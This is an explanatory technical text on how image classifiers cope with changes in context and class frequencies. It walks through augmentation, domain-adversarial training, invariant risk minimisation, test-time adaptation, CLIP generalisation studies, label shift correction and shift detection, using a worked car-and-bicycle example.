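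The approach already gives useful results when the differences are more common. The researchers compared pictures of pedestrians from Boston and Singapore, as a company might before sending its vehicles to a new city. They confirmed all eight top-ranked descriptions using annotations or public statistics. Five were about construction workers or building sites, which were more common in Singapore. Another was about people wearing T-shirts more often in Singapore, which fits its average temperature of 27.8 °C, compared with 11.0 °C in Boston.

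The result is a list of differences that doesn't show which ones affect the classifier. For example, reflective work vests might affect a pedestrian detector even though T-shirts may not. To find out, the developer still has to measure the detector's recall on people in work vests, which requires labelled pictures of them.

*RadDiff* (2026) describes differences between sets of medical scans and comes with 57 pairs of sets whose differences experts have confirmed. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) describes whole image sets and also performed well at describing differences between them.

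### Specifying context by rule

Developers of automated vehicles state the conditions in which a vehicle is allowed to operate, instead of trying to describe every context it may meet. These conditions form the vehicle's operational design domain. A simple one might be "by day, without fog, below 50 km/h, on the mapped streets of one district". According to Hodge and colleagues, the domain comes from descriptions of the environment and the system, and the safety assurances can't be assumed to hold outside it.

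Restricting when the vehicle may drive avoids some of the difficulties. The developer doesn't have to predict how the classifier behaves in snow if the vehicle stays parked when it snows. A rule can also replace a vague boundary with a precise one, such as a visibility of at least 200 metres. But the classifier's recall may already have dropped at 300 metres or may still be good at 100, and only tests in fog of different densities can show which.

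The vehicle must also detect when a rule no longer applies. Fog can appear partway along a street, and it may be hard to distinguish from a dirty lens in camera images. Hodge and colleagues list rain or fog heavier than the maximum the designers expected as one cause of covariate shift, and they stress that recognising the edge of the domain is difficult in complex surroundings. Recognising it requires monitoring while the vehicle drives.

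A model can also have gaps inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a detector for European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside its domain. A rare European sign is inside, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The detector may also fail to learn a particular European sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The written domain covers both European signs, so reading it wouldn't reveal either gap.

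Rules restrict only the attributes that somebody has named. The example rule about daylight, fog, speed and mapped streets could permit driving in both Boston and Singapore, and it doesn't mention construction workers. A developer could add "no building sites", but would first have to know that building sites matter, and each new restriction leaves fewer streets on which the vehicle can drive. At level 5, the highest level in the most common classification of automated vehicles, the operational design domain has no restrictions on where or when the vehicle can operate, so it doesn't exclude any context.

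## Compensating for context shift without naming the context

Developers who can't list the contexts a classifier will be used in can still train it to be robust to change, or adapt it to new images as they arrive. Instead of a description of the new context, these methods rely on an assumption about it, for example that it affects every class in the same way. If the assumption is false, a method may not help or may make the classifier worse, and unlabelled target images won't necessarily reveal the problem.

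### Altering the training images

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images and keeps their labels. Typical alterations are mirroring, cropping and colour jitter, which changes brightness and colour at random. If the same bicycle appears in twenty colours during training, the network learns that colour is a poor guide to whether an image shows a bicycle.

Importance weights can't help with an empty group, but augmentation can fill it. A developer who has no pictures of bicycles at night can darken some daytime pictures and use them in place of draws from p(x|y, c). How well this works depends on how closely the altered pictures resemble real nights. Dividing all pixel values by ten lowers the sky's brightness from about 200 in daytime to the 20 of a night sky, but it doesn't add lit headlights. A network trained on such pictures may learn to recognize a car by its dark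 outline, which the glare of real headlights often hides.

An alteration can also destroy information that the label depends on. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so rotating digits freely while keeping their labels teaches the network wrong answers. Other harmful alterations are harder to foresee. Wiles and colleagues found that colour jitter was essential on two datasets of simple coloured objects but harmful on microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. They suggest that a network may waste capacity on alterations that don't match any real variation.

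Developers can also let a network learn the alteration. CycleGAN learns from two unpaired sets of pictures how to convert one kind into the other. Given day and night pictures, it can learn to add headlights, because the night pictures contain them. But somebody has to sort the pictures into day and night first, so this version still needs a recorded context. It also assumes that the conversion changes only the context. If most of the day pictures show cars and most of the night pictures show bicycles, CycleGAN may learn to turn cars into bicycles, and the altered copies will have the wrong labels.

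### Features that hide an image's origin

Domain-adversarial training uses unlabelled target images to find out what has changed. The network has three parts. The first, f, reduces each image to a list of features. The second, h, predicts the label from those features, and learns from labelled source images. The third, d, tries to tell from the same features whether an image comes from the source or the target. Training adjusts f to help h and hinder d:

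minimise over f and h, maximise over d: label loss(f, h) − λ × origin loss(f, d)

The constant λ sets the weight on hiding an image's origin relative to predicting its label. If the target contains more night images than the source, darkness helps d identify target images, so training pushes f to drop features that depend on darkness, without anyone having to specify that the lighting has changed.

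The method assumes that images with the same features have the same label in source and target, but it can't check this because it has no target labels. Suppose cars and bicycles are equally common in both sets, and f reduces every image to a single "yes" or "no". In the source, f gives "yes" for every bicycle and "no" for every car, and in the target it does the reverse. Half the images in each set give "yes", so d can only guess which set an image came from, and the training objective is as good as it can be. Yet the classifier labels every source image correctly and every target image wrongly.

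Such a complete reversal is unlikely with real photographs, since bicycles in the target usually still resemble bicycles in the source. Partial mismatches are more plausible. For example, cars at night may have the same features as bicycles by day. A change in class frequencies also causes mismatches, because the features can then match overall only if h cannot distinguish some cars from bicycles.

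The method also works without target images if the developer has recorded several contexts in the source. Then d learns to predict the context, such as the hospital that supplied a tissue image, and f learns features that don't reveal it. This assumes that features which don't reveal the known hospitals will also work at a new one. Among the methods of this general type that Wiles and colleagues tested, domain-adversarial training did best overall, and it was one of the best methods for tissue from new hospitals. But it rarely did much better than simple augmentation. In the GeoNet experiments, no adaptation method beat the unadapted network.

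### Features that work in every recorded environment

Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every recorded environment, needs labelled images from at least two environments but nothing from the target. In its practical form, it adds a penalty to the usual loss:

minimise over φ: Σ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(wφ) at w = 1)² ]

Here φ is the network's score for an image, Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and the sum is over the environments. Multiplying all the scores by the number w makes the network more or less confident. If the slope is zero, a small change in confidence wouldn't improve the loss in that environment.

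In the digits example of Lin and colleagues, shape matches the label in 75% of images in every environment, while colour matches it in 80% in environment A and 90% in environment B. A network that uses colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in A and underconfident in B, so the slope is nonzero in both and the network incurs a penalty. A network that uses shape with 75% confidence incurs no penalty, because its confidence matches its accuracy in both environments. With a large enough λ, training therefore produces a network that uses shape, even though colour predicts the label more accurately in the training data.

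The method assumes that a relation that holds in every training environment will also hold in the target. If colour matched the label in 85% of images in both A and B, the penalty would not discourage the network from using colour. The network would then rely mainly on colour and fail in a target where colour matched the label only 10% of the time. Real environments can easily share a misleading feature like this. For example, if ten traffic cameras all film bicycles beside a white cycle-lane line, the penalty would not discourage the network from using the line to identify bicycles. Adding more cameras helps only if some of them film streets without the line. Inferring environments that nobody recorded requires further assumptions.

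Liang and Zou tested both invariant risk minimisation and a domain-adversarial method that takes the classes into account. The table shows accuracy for their smallest and largest changes in surroundings:

| Task | Change | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | Smallest | 84.4% | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| Cat or dog | Largest | 24.0% | 34.1% | 32.6% |
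| Bus or truck | Smallest | 95.0% | 86.3% | 94.4% |
| Bus or truck | Largest | 60.9% | 63.4% | 58.4% |
| Elephant or horse | Smallest | 96.4% | 94.3% | 92.1% |
| Elephant or horse | Largest | 72.9% | 75.0% | 77.9% |
| Bowl or cup | Smallest | 88.8% | 88.3% | 87.9% |
| Bowl or cup | Largest | 27.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation did worse than ordinary training for the smallest change in every task and better for the largest. We'd expect this if it discards clues that are useful as long as the surroundings stay similar. But the gain of 10 points for dogs comes from only 13 of 129 pictures, and accuracy is still far below the 50% expected from guessing. The test pictures in each task also show only one of the two classes, such as dogs near shelves, so a method that answered "dog" more often would score higher even if it were no better at telling dogs from cats.

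### Recomputing averages on new images

Some methods adjust the trained network once target images are available. Many image networks rescale each internal feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that later layers receive values in a familiar range. These normalisation statistics usually come from training. The simplest method recomputes them from a batch of target images, which requires no labels or further training.

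Suppose one feature responds to the contrast of thin lines, such as spokes. In clear weather it has the value 2 for cars and 6 for bicycles. With equal numbers of both, its average is 4 and its standard deviation is 2. The network answers "bicycle" if the rescaled value is above zero. Fog then halves the contrast:

| | Cars | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, original value | 2 | 6 |
| Clear weather, rescaled | −1 | +1 |
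| Fog, original value | 1 | 3 |
| Fog, rescaled with the old statistics | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Fog, rescaled with new statistics | −1 | +1 |

With the old statistics, the network labels every bicycle in the fog as a car. In the fog, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. Rescaling with these values restores exactly the numbers the later layers were trained on, and no one has to identify the change as fog.

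The method assumes that the new context shifts or stretches each feature in the same way for all classes. If the change reverses the order of the classes, new statistics can't correct for it. For example, if headlights raised the value for cars at night to 5 and darkness lowered the value for bicycles to 3, the rescaled values would be +1 for cars and −1 for bicycles, and every answer would be wrong.

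Mixed conditions cause a milder failure. If half the batch shows clear weather and half shows fog, the average is 3, so bicycles in the fog have a rescaled value of zero and the network can't classify them. Small batches are also unreliable. When the classes are equally common, one in eight batches of four images contains only cars or only bicycles, and the method then treats small differences within one class as differences between the two. A lasting change in class frequencies distorts the averages in a similar way.

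### Making predictions more confident

TENT, short for "test entropy minimisation", also recomputes these statistics, and then trains part of the network on the target images. Since it has no labels, it reduces the entropy of the predictions, which measures how uncertain they are:

H = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x)

With natural logarithms, a prediction of 60% car and 40% bicycle has an entropy of 0.67, and a prediction of 90% car and 10% bicycle has an entropy of 0.33. TENT changes only the factor and offset that the network applies to each feature after rescaling it, which limits how far the network can drift from its original training.

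TENT relies on the network's more likely answers being mostly right. If the network gives a foggy picture a 60% chance of showing a bicycle, and pictures like it usually do show bicycles, raising that probability tends to make the network more certain of a correct answer. But the example classifier labels half of the bicycles at night as cars. TENT would make it more certain of those wrong answers, and might also make it label as cars some similar pictures that it had labelled correctly. Falling entropy doesn't show that accuracy is rising, because a network that answers "car" with complete certainty for every image has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value.

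### A comparison of 19 methods in 2022

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare these approaches. Their 19 methods included different types of network, hand-designed and learned augmentation, domain-adversarial training, invariant risk minimisation, recomputed normalisation statistics, and pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large, general image collection. They did not test TENT. Four of the six datasets showed simple objects, and the other two showed tissue and wildlife.

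The best method depended on how the context changed. Learned augmentation with CycleGAN most consistently performed best when the training data tied a context to a class, and pretraining did when a context was merely rare in training. For contexts absent from training, pretraining and standard augmentation were the most reliable. The more complex methods, including the adaptive ones, improved results little, if at all.

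Results also varied with the dataset and the choice of label. Pretraining worked best on the simple objects, but other methods beat it on the tissue images and the wildlife photographs. Hand-designed augmentation did poorly when the training set was small. In a dataset of coloured shapes, all the methods were perfectly accurate on unseen shapes when the label was colour, but not on unseen colours when the label was shape.

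These figures may be too optimistic for a developer without target labels. The researchers chose each method's settings by its accuracy on labelled validation images, which in most of the tests had the same distribution as the test images. They conclude that a developer can't choose the best method beforehand from the dataset alone, and recommend starting with augmentation that imitates a known variation. Part of the problem remains, since the developer has to know what varies.

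### Pretraining on pictures from the internet

Pretraining uses a very large collection of images, in the hope that it covers whatever the target contains, so that nobody has to describe the context. The networks that Wiles and colleagues pretrained learned from ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images. Newer systems learn from hundreds of millions. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. It turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and training makes a picture's list similar to its own caption's list and different from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a bicycle" and "a photo of a car" and chooses the closest.

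CLIP does much better than earlier networks on test sets designed to differ from ImageNet, such as sketches of the same classes. Training on varied pictures may have given it features that work in contexts absent from its training data. Or its training set may have been so large that it already contained sketches of nearly everything. In that case, the test involves almost no context shift for CLIP, though it does for a network trained on ImageNet.

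### The case that CLIP generalises

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP depends on training pictures that closely resemble the test images. They started with about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned internet pictures, and added ImageNet. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that image, so that the sketches were as unfamiliar to CLIP as to a network trained on ImageNet alone.

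Removing these 8.3 million lookalikes and retraining CLIP lowered its accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, would reach about 14% on the sketches. Most of CLIP's advantage therefore remained, and the researchers attribute it to the scale and diversity of the training data.

The original CLIP still did better on sketches similar to its training data, recognising 69% of those with near-copies there but only 35% of those with no similar counterpart. Part of this difference may arise because unusual sketches are harder to recognise anyway. The retraining experiment avoids that problem because it tests the same sketches before and after the removal.

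### The case that CLIP had seen similar images

Removing close matches for a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of many other things in the training set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined the remaining images with a classifier trained to separate photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. At least 6.4% of the earlier study's most heavily pruned training set consisted of renditions, so CLIP had still been trained on millions of them.

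The researchers then built a training set of 57 million images that contained almost nothing but photographs, and compared it with other sets of the same size. They also removed photographs from the rendition tests and renditions from the photograph tests:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
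| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them, while its accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, which suggests that more photographs alone wouldn't close the gap. The researchers conclude that training on internet data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

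The word "illusion" may be too strong. An accuracy of 17.8% is low, but far above chance for hundreds of classes, so some of what CLIP learned from photographs carried over to drawings. Networks that had trained on more photographs also needed to train on far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them.

### Partial generalisation

The two results are compatible. CLIP can recognise a sketched dog without having seen very similar sketches of dogs, but it does much worse if it has hardly seen any drawings. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) tested cases between these extremes by training smaller CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles.

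When trained almost entirely on photographs, their model recognised 19.5% of the test sketches. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Adding sketches of the tested classes as well raised it to 44.3%, so the other styles alone produced about 43% of the total gain. However, the models failed on very simple doodles even after training on all the other styles. The researchers found that the models' internal features for such doodles had little in common with those for other pictures.

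Adding sketches of only some classes to the training data slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the other classes, to 28.1%, compared with using no sketches at all. With sketches of unrelated objects that weren't among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. The model had probably learned to associate the sketch style with the classes it had seen as sketches. Similarly, a developer who adds night pictures of cars but none of bicycles may train a classifier to associate darkness with cars.

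These experiments mostly concern drawing styles. The training set of 57 million photographs could still include some taken in fog or at night. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect similar results for other kinds of context, but admit that some would be harder to separate cleanly. The question remains open for light and weather. The assumption behind pretraining is safest for contexts that are common in pictures on the internet, and a developer often can't check which contexts a commercial model's training data contained.

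### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Current vision-language models combine an image network with a language model to answer questions about pictures. They handle many changes that caused errors in earlier networks, but small changes of other kinds can still greatly reduce their accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models with publicly available weights on 49 kinds of image alteration, most at three strengths. Its main results cover nine of the models. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, these nine answered about 88% of the questions correctly when the pictures were unaltered.

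How bad an altered picture looks to a person was a poor guide to how much the alteration affected the models. Reducing brightness to a tenth lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.6 points, although the drop was about 4 points in a separate breakdown for the Qwen models. Heavy image compression lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by 0.3 points. But a slight blur like that of frosted glass lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, more than stronger versions of the same blur did. Accuracy fell most, by between 26 and 34 points, after a resampling step that enlarged the picture sixfold.

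Fog, frost, snow and rain never ranked among the five most harmful alterations for any of the nine models on MMBench. But at the highest strength, each model's fifth most harmful alteration still lowered its score by roughly 6 to 13 points, so weather could have lowered scores by several points too. The tests also laid artificial weather over existing pictures, whereas real snow changes the road, people's clothes and the traffic. None of the 49 alterations replaced the background. Kempf and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP was vulnerable to spurious correlations, the kind of error that a changed background can reveal.

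*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common kinds of image damage, presumably because such damage is common in their training data, but it lists noise, blur and snow among the changes that affect them more. The explanation fits the small effect of compression, since compressed pictures are common online, but neither study tested it by removing such pictures from the training data. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because most of these models divide a picture into small patches, and resampling or bending the picture disturbs the patterns within each patch.

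A small drop in accuracy can also mean that a model barely used the picture. Without any picture, the nine models' accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, but by only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions from subjects such as science and art. Altering the pictures also usually lowered accuracy less on MMMU-Pro, and for one model the alterations raised accuracy on average. *Response Wide Shut?* reports a related effect, in which damaging the picture changed a model's answers less than its internal features, because some of the visual information never reached the answers.

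Accuracy can also hide other changes. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 19 kinds of image damage at five strengths. Mild damage sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was right. This is a concern for methods such as TENT, which adapt a network by trusting its more confident answers. The study deliberately used questions on which damage changed the models' predictions, so its results don't show how often damage has this effect in general.

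## When class frequencies and context change together

When class frequencies and context both change, or when a developer mistakes one change for the other, a correction designed for only one of them can make the classifier worse.

### Nightfall mistaken for a fall in bicycles

Suppose night images rise from 10% to 50% of each class, while half the images still show bicycles. The classifier from the earlier example now recognises 72.5% of the bicycles and mislabels 7.5% of the cars as bicycles. It therefore answers "bicycle" for

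0.5 × 72.5% + 0.5 × 7.5% = 40%

of the images, down from 48% in the source. A developer who believes that only the class frequencies have changed puts this figure into the label shift estimator, together with the rates measured on the source:

(40% − 5.5%) / (90.5% − 5.5%) = 40.6%

The developer would estimate that bicycles have fallen from 50% to about 41% of the traffic, although their true share is still 50%. The developer would also expect an accuracy of 92.9%, slightly higher than in the source, although the true accuracy has dropped to 82.5%.

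Correcting the outputs then makes the errors worse. The class weights would be 0.81 for bicycles and 1.19 for cars, which raises the threshold for answering "bicycle" from 50% to 59%. The classifier already misses half the bicycles at night. If one in five of the night bicycles it recognises had a probability between 50% and 59%, its recall for bicycles at night would fall from 50% to 40%. Some cars it had labelled as bicycles would get the right label. But if the original probabilities are still accurate, most images in that range show bicycles, so the correction would lose more right answers than it gained.

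Collecting more images would not reveal the mistake. The share of "bicycle" answers depends on two unknowns, the share of bicycles and the share of night images, and a single number can't determine both. All of these targets produce exactly 40% "bicycle" answers:

| Night images in each class | Bicycles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.6% | 92.9% |
| 30% | 44.7% | 88.1% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 82.5% |
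| 100% | 75.0% | 60.0% |

The classifier's probabilities contain more information than its answers and might separate these cases, for example if night images produce many outputs near 50%, though this is not guaranteed. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, note that a change in how medical images look can alter a classifier's outputs in much the same way as a change in how common a disease is. They warn that correcting for label shift can badly damage calibration if the images themselves have changed.

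### What a day-or-night record adds

If the camera's clock shows which images come from the night, the developer can apply the estimator separately to each part of the target. In the example, the classifier answers "bicycle" for 50% of the day images and 30% of the night images:

day: (50% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 50%

night: (30% − 10%) / (50% − 10%) = 50%

If the share of bicycles had really fallen to 41% and night images still made up 10%, the classifier would have answered "bicycle" for 41.5% of the day images and 26.2% of the night images. We can therefore use the record to distinguish two explanations that fit the overall predictions equally well.

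It doesn't help the classifier recognise bicycles in the dark, though, and the same mistake can happen again within a context. Suppose the new nights are also rainy, and rain lowers recall for bicycles at night from 50% to 40%. The classifier then labels 25% of the night images as bicycles, and the estimated share of bicycles at night falls to 37.5%, although half the vehicles are still bicycles.

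Sometimes only the source images have a record of the context. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, handle this case by treating the class and the context together as one expanded label, such as "bicycle at night". If p(x|y, c) stays fixed, any change in class frequencies, context or the relation between them is then a label shift among groups. Their method uses expectation-maximisation to estimate the group frequencies from unlabelled target images, and adapts the classifier to them. In the notation used here, the corrected probability of a class is a sum over its contexts:

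q(y|x) ∝ Σ w(c, y) p(c, y|x)

In the earlier example where night becomes tied to bicycles instead of cars, an image too dark to show anything has a 10% chance of being a car in the target, instead of 90%. The class frequencies haven't changed, so an ordinary label shift correction leaves the estimate at 90%. The group weights, which are 2% / 18% = 1/9 for cars at night and 18% / 2% = 9 for bicycles at night, correct the estimate to 10%.

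Sun and colleagues report that their method outperformed both ordinary training and methods that look for features unaffected by the shift, in tests that included images, text and the CheXpert chest X-rays. The method needs every target group to occur in the source. It also needs accurate probabilities for each group, which become harder to get as the number of groups grows. If night images become equally more common in both classes, the method avoids the harmful correction but doesn't recover the lost accuracy.

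### Why aligning images fails when classes change

Methods that align source and target images can make the opposite mistake of treating a change in class frequencies as a change in context. If bicycles fall from 50% of source images to 20% of target images, any feature that identifies bicycles also helps predict which set an image came from. Domain-adversarial training suppresses features that predict this, so it weakens features the classifier needs.

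If the features of source and target images match perfectly, the classifier must predict "bicycle" equally often in both, because its predictions depend only on the features. If it makes no mistakes on the source, it predicts "bicycle" for 50% of the images. But only 20% of the target images show bicycles, so at least 30% of the target images must be cars mislabeled as bicycles. If it instead predicts "bicycle" for 20% of the images, to match the target, it must miss bicycles in at least 30% of the source images. For any share of "bicycle" predictions, the two error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points.

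Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general bound of this kind for two classes. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, d, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × [d(class frequencies) − d(features)]²

Each d measures how much the source and target differ, and the bound applies if the class frequencies differ at least as much as the features. The proof extends the counting argument. The classifier computes its answers from the features, so the distribution of its answers can't differ more between source and target than the features do. If the class frequencies differ by more than that, the distribution of answers must differ from that of the true labels in the source, the target or both. A few errors can only produce a small mismatch,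 so if the class frequencies differ much more than the features, the classifier must make some minimum number of errors.

When bicycles fall from 50% to 20% of images, the distance between the class frequencies is 0.27. With perfectly matching features, the bound is ½ × 0.27², or about 3.7 percentage points. This is far below the 30 points from counting, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't the tightest possible. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) points out that if the features match perfectly and the classifier makes no errors on the source, its error on the target must be at least as large as the bound.

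The bound doesn't rule out alignment in practice, because real features never match perfectly. The bound is zero if the features differ as much as the class frequencies do. It is also zero when the class frequencies are equal, although alignment can still fail in that case.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a domain-adversarial network to transfer digit recognition between datasets, using four pairs with somewhat different class frequencies. Accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. The decline fits the theory, but the digits also looked different in each dataset, so the network may have matched some digits in the source with different digits in the target. The researchers saw a similar decline in further tests with artificially unbalanced classes.

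### Relaxed label shift

Real changes in class frequencies often come with some change in the images. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatments, the ages of the patients and the virus itself. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, use this example to introduce "relaxed label shift", in which p(y) can change freely but p(x|y) can change only a little:

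max over y of D(p(x|y), q(x|y)) ≤ ε

D is some measure of the distance between two distributions, and ε is a small number. When ε = 0, this is ordinary label shift. The definition leaves open how small ε must be. If day and night images are easy to tell apart, the rise in night images from 10% to 50% moves 40% of each class from day to night, which few people would call a small change. Garg and colleagues concede that such distances are hard to check with a limited number of images. Their experiments rely on differences between existing datasets instead of a fixed ε.

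They took 14 datasets of images, text and tables, which provide 56 pairs of source and target. They used each pair with the target's original class frequencies and with new ones drawn at four levels of severity. Repeating these five settings with two random seeds gave 560 pairs. They did not change the source frequencies, because a developer can often choose the training data but has little control over the target. They trained more than 30,000 models with 13 adaptation methods.

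When class frequencies changed little or not at all, the methods often did better than a classifier trained only on the source. Under the most severe changes, all the popular methods except Noisy Student did worse than that classifier on average. Noisy Student trains a new network on an earlier network's labels for the target images. The methods that did worse included domain-adversarial training, recomputed normalisation statistics, and TENT, which makes predictions more confident. The lower bound explains only the failure of alignment methods, so the other failures need other explanations. A likely explanation for normalisation statistics is that a change in class frequencies distorts the averages.

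Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any of the methods:

1. During training, balance the classes. The source labels are known. For the target, label the images with the current classifier and draw equal numbers from each predicted class. Repeat this in every pass through the data.
2. After training, estimate the target's class frequencies with a label shift estimator and adjust the classifier's outputs to match.

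The balancing step removes much of the difference in class frequencies that interferes with adaptation, and the later adjustment accounts for the real frequencies. The balancing is imperfect because some predicted labels are wrong. Suppose a target of 1,000 images has 200 bicycles and 800 cars, and the classifier recognises 80% of the bicycles but also labels 10% of the cars as bicycles. Of the 240 images it labels "bicycle", 160 show bicycles, as do 40 of the other 760. Drawing equally from the two groups raises the share of bicycles from 20% to 36%, short of the 50% that correct labels would give. With a balanced source and perfectly matching features, the smallest possible sum of the source and target error rates then falls from 30 percentage points to 14.

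When class frequencies changed a lot, the two corrections, balancing and adjusting the outputs, often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. When the frequencies didn't change, the corrections changed accuracy by less than half a point. Balancing helped in nearly all cases. Adjusting the outputs helped under severe changes but slightly lowered accuracy for three of the methods when the change was small. Methods designed for relaxed label shift often did worse than ordinary methods with these corrections, and under severe changes they often did worse than no adaptation.

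It may seem surprising that the adjustment works, since the estimator assumes that p(x|y) is fixed. Part of the reason may be that adaptation makes this assumption less wrong. Suppose adaptation raises the example classifier's recall for bicycles at night from 50% to 80% and leaves everything else alone. Its recall for all bicycles is then 93.5% in the source and 87.5% in the darker target, and it answers "bicycle" for 47.5% of the target images. The estimator now returns

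(47.5% − 5.5%) / (93.5% − 5.5%) = 47.7%

This estimate is much closer to the true 50% than the earlier 40.6%. In the experiments, adapted classifiers also usually gave better estimates than unadapted ones for images and tables, but not for text.

No method was best on every dataset. For images, FixMatch combined with both corrections was the most accurate on average. FixMatch trains a network to give the same answer to different alterations of a target image. For text, the unadapted classifier with adjusted outputs did best. Garg and colleagues created the changes in class frequencies by sampling, so they were unrelated to the changes in the images, although in reality one cause may produce both.

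### Damage from several changes at once

Changes in class frequencies and context can do more or less damage together than separately. If bicycles rise from 50% to 80% of the images and the share of night images stays the same, the example classifier's accuracy falls by 1.2 points. If night images rise to 50% of each class and the class frequencies stay the same, it falls by 10 points. If both happen, it falls by 16 points, to 76.5%, because the bicycles that the classifier misses at night now make up a larger share of the images. If bicycles instead fall to 20% while night images rise to 50% of each class, accuracy falls by only 4 points.

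*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* looked for such effects in 168 pairs of source and target. It combined the three changes described by Wiles and colleagues, in which a context is tied to a class, rare in the source or absent from it. These are mostly changes in context, and class frequencies matter mainly in the real datasets, such as wildlife photographs with new cameras and uneven numbers of each animal. The study compared 26 methods and trained more than 100,000 models. The methods received no target images, so they had to prepare a classifier for changes in advance and could not adapt it to a particular target.

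Combined changes were usually harder than single ones. The exception was a context tied to a class, which was so damaging that adding a rare or new context made almost no difference. By itself, it did more harm than the other two together. This comparison relied mainly on two datasets because the others had too few images to keep the training sets the same size. Methods that helped with one change also tended to help with others, even if they were designed for only one.

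The table shows the average accuracy of selected methods. In the controlled datasets, the researchers created the changes themselves. The real datasets contain wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue samples.

| Training method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real, from scratch | Real, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
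| Standard augmentation (four methods) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Group robust optimisation | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

The researchers conclude that simple augmentation gives the best overall results on both kinds of data. Their figures support this for pretrained networks. But for networks trained from scratch on real images, all four kinds of augmentation did worse than ordinary training with the same network. Pretraining helped much more consistently than augmentation.

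They also tested general vision-language models without further training. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 82.6% accuracy on the controlled datasets but 45.2% on the real ones. Rewording the question changed another model's accuracy by 37 points. Much newer models exist now, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Detecting that something has changed

Before choosing a correction, a developer has to notice that the data have changed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to detect a change without target labels. Each method reduced the images to a few numbers, then tested statistically for a difference between source and target. The best method overall used the probabilities from an ordinary classifier. It tested each class's probabilities separately, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests.

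The table shows how often this method detected various changes to handwritten digits and small photographs, depending on how many target images it received:

| Change in the target | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some or all of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Images rotated, moved and enlarged | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Both | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Slight noise added | 3% | 10% | 10% |

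The method detected altered images more easily than missing ones, although the theory behind it assumes label shift. Removing one class out of ten is a small change, which explains part of the difference. The combination was the easiest of the four to detect, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The combination always altered half the images, while the test of alterations alone included cases where only a tenth were altered. An alarm from this test doesn't show which change caused it.

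The test also doesn't show whether the change matters. With 10,000 images, it detected a difference even between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers usually treat as draws from the same distribution. The sixes slanted differently in the two sets, with no noticeable effect on accuracy. To separate harmful changes from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to pick out the images that look most typical of the target, and have people label only those. If the original classifier does badly on them, the change is probably harmful.

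Testing on only the most typical target images requires few labels, but it can overstate the drop in accuracy. In the running example, those would be night images, on which accuracy is 70%, compared with 82.5% on all target images.

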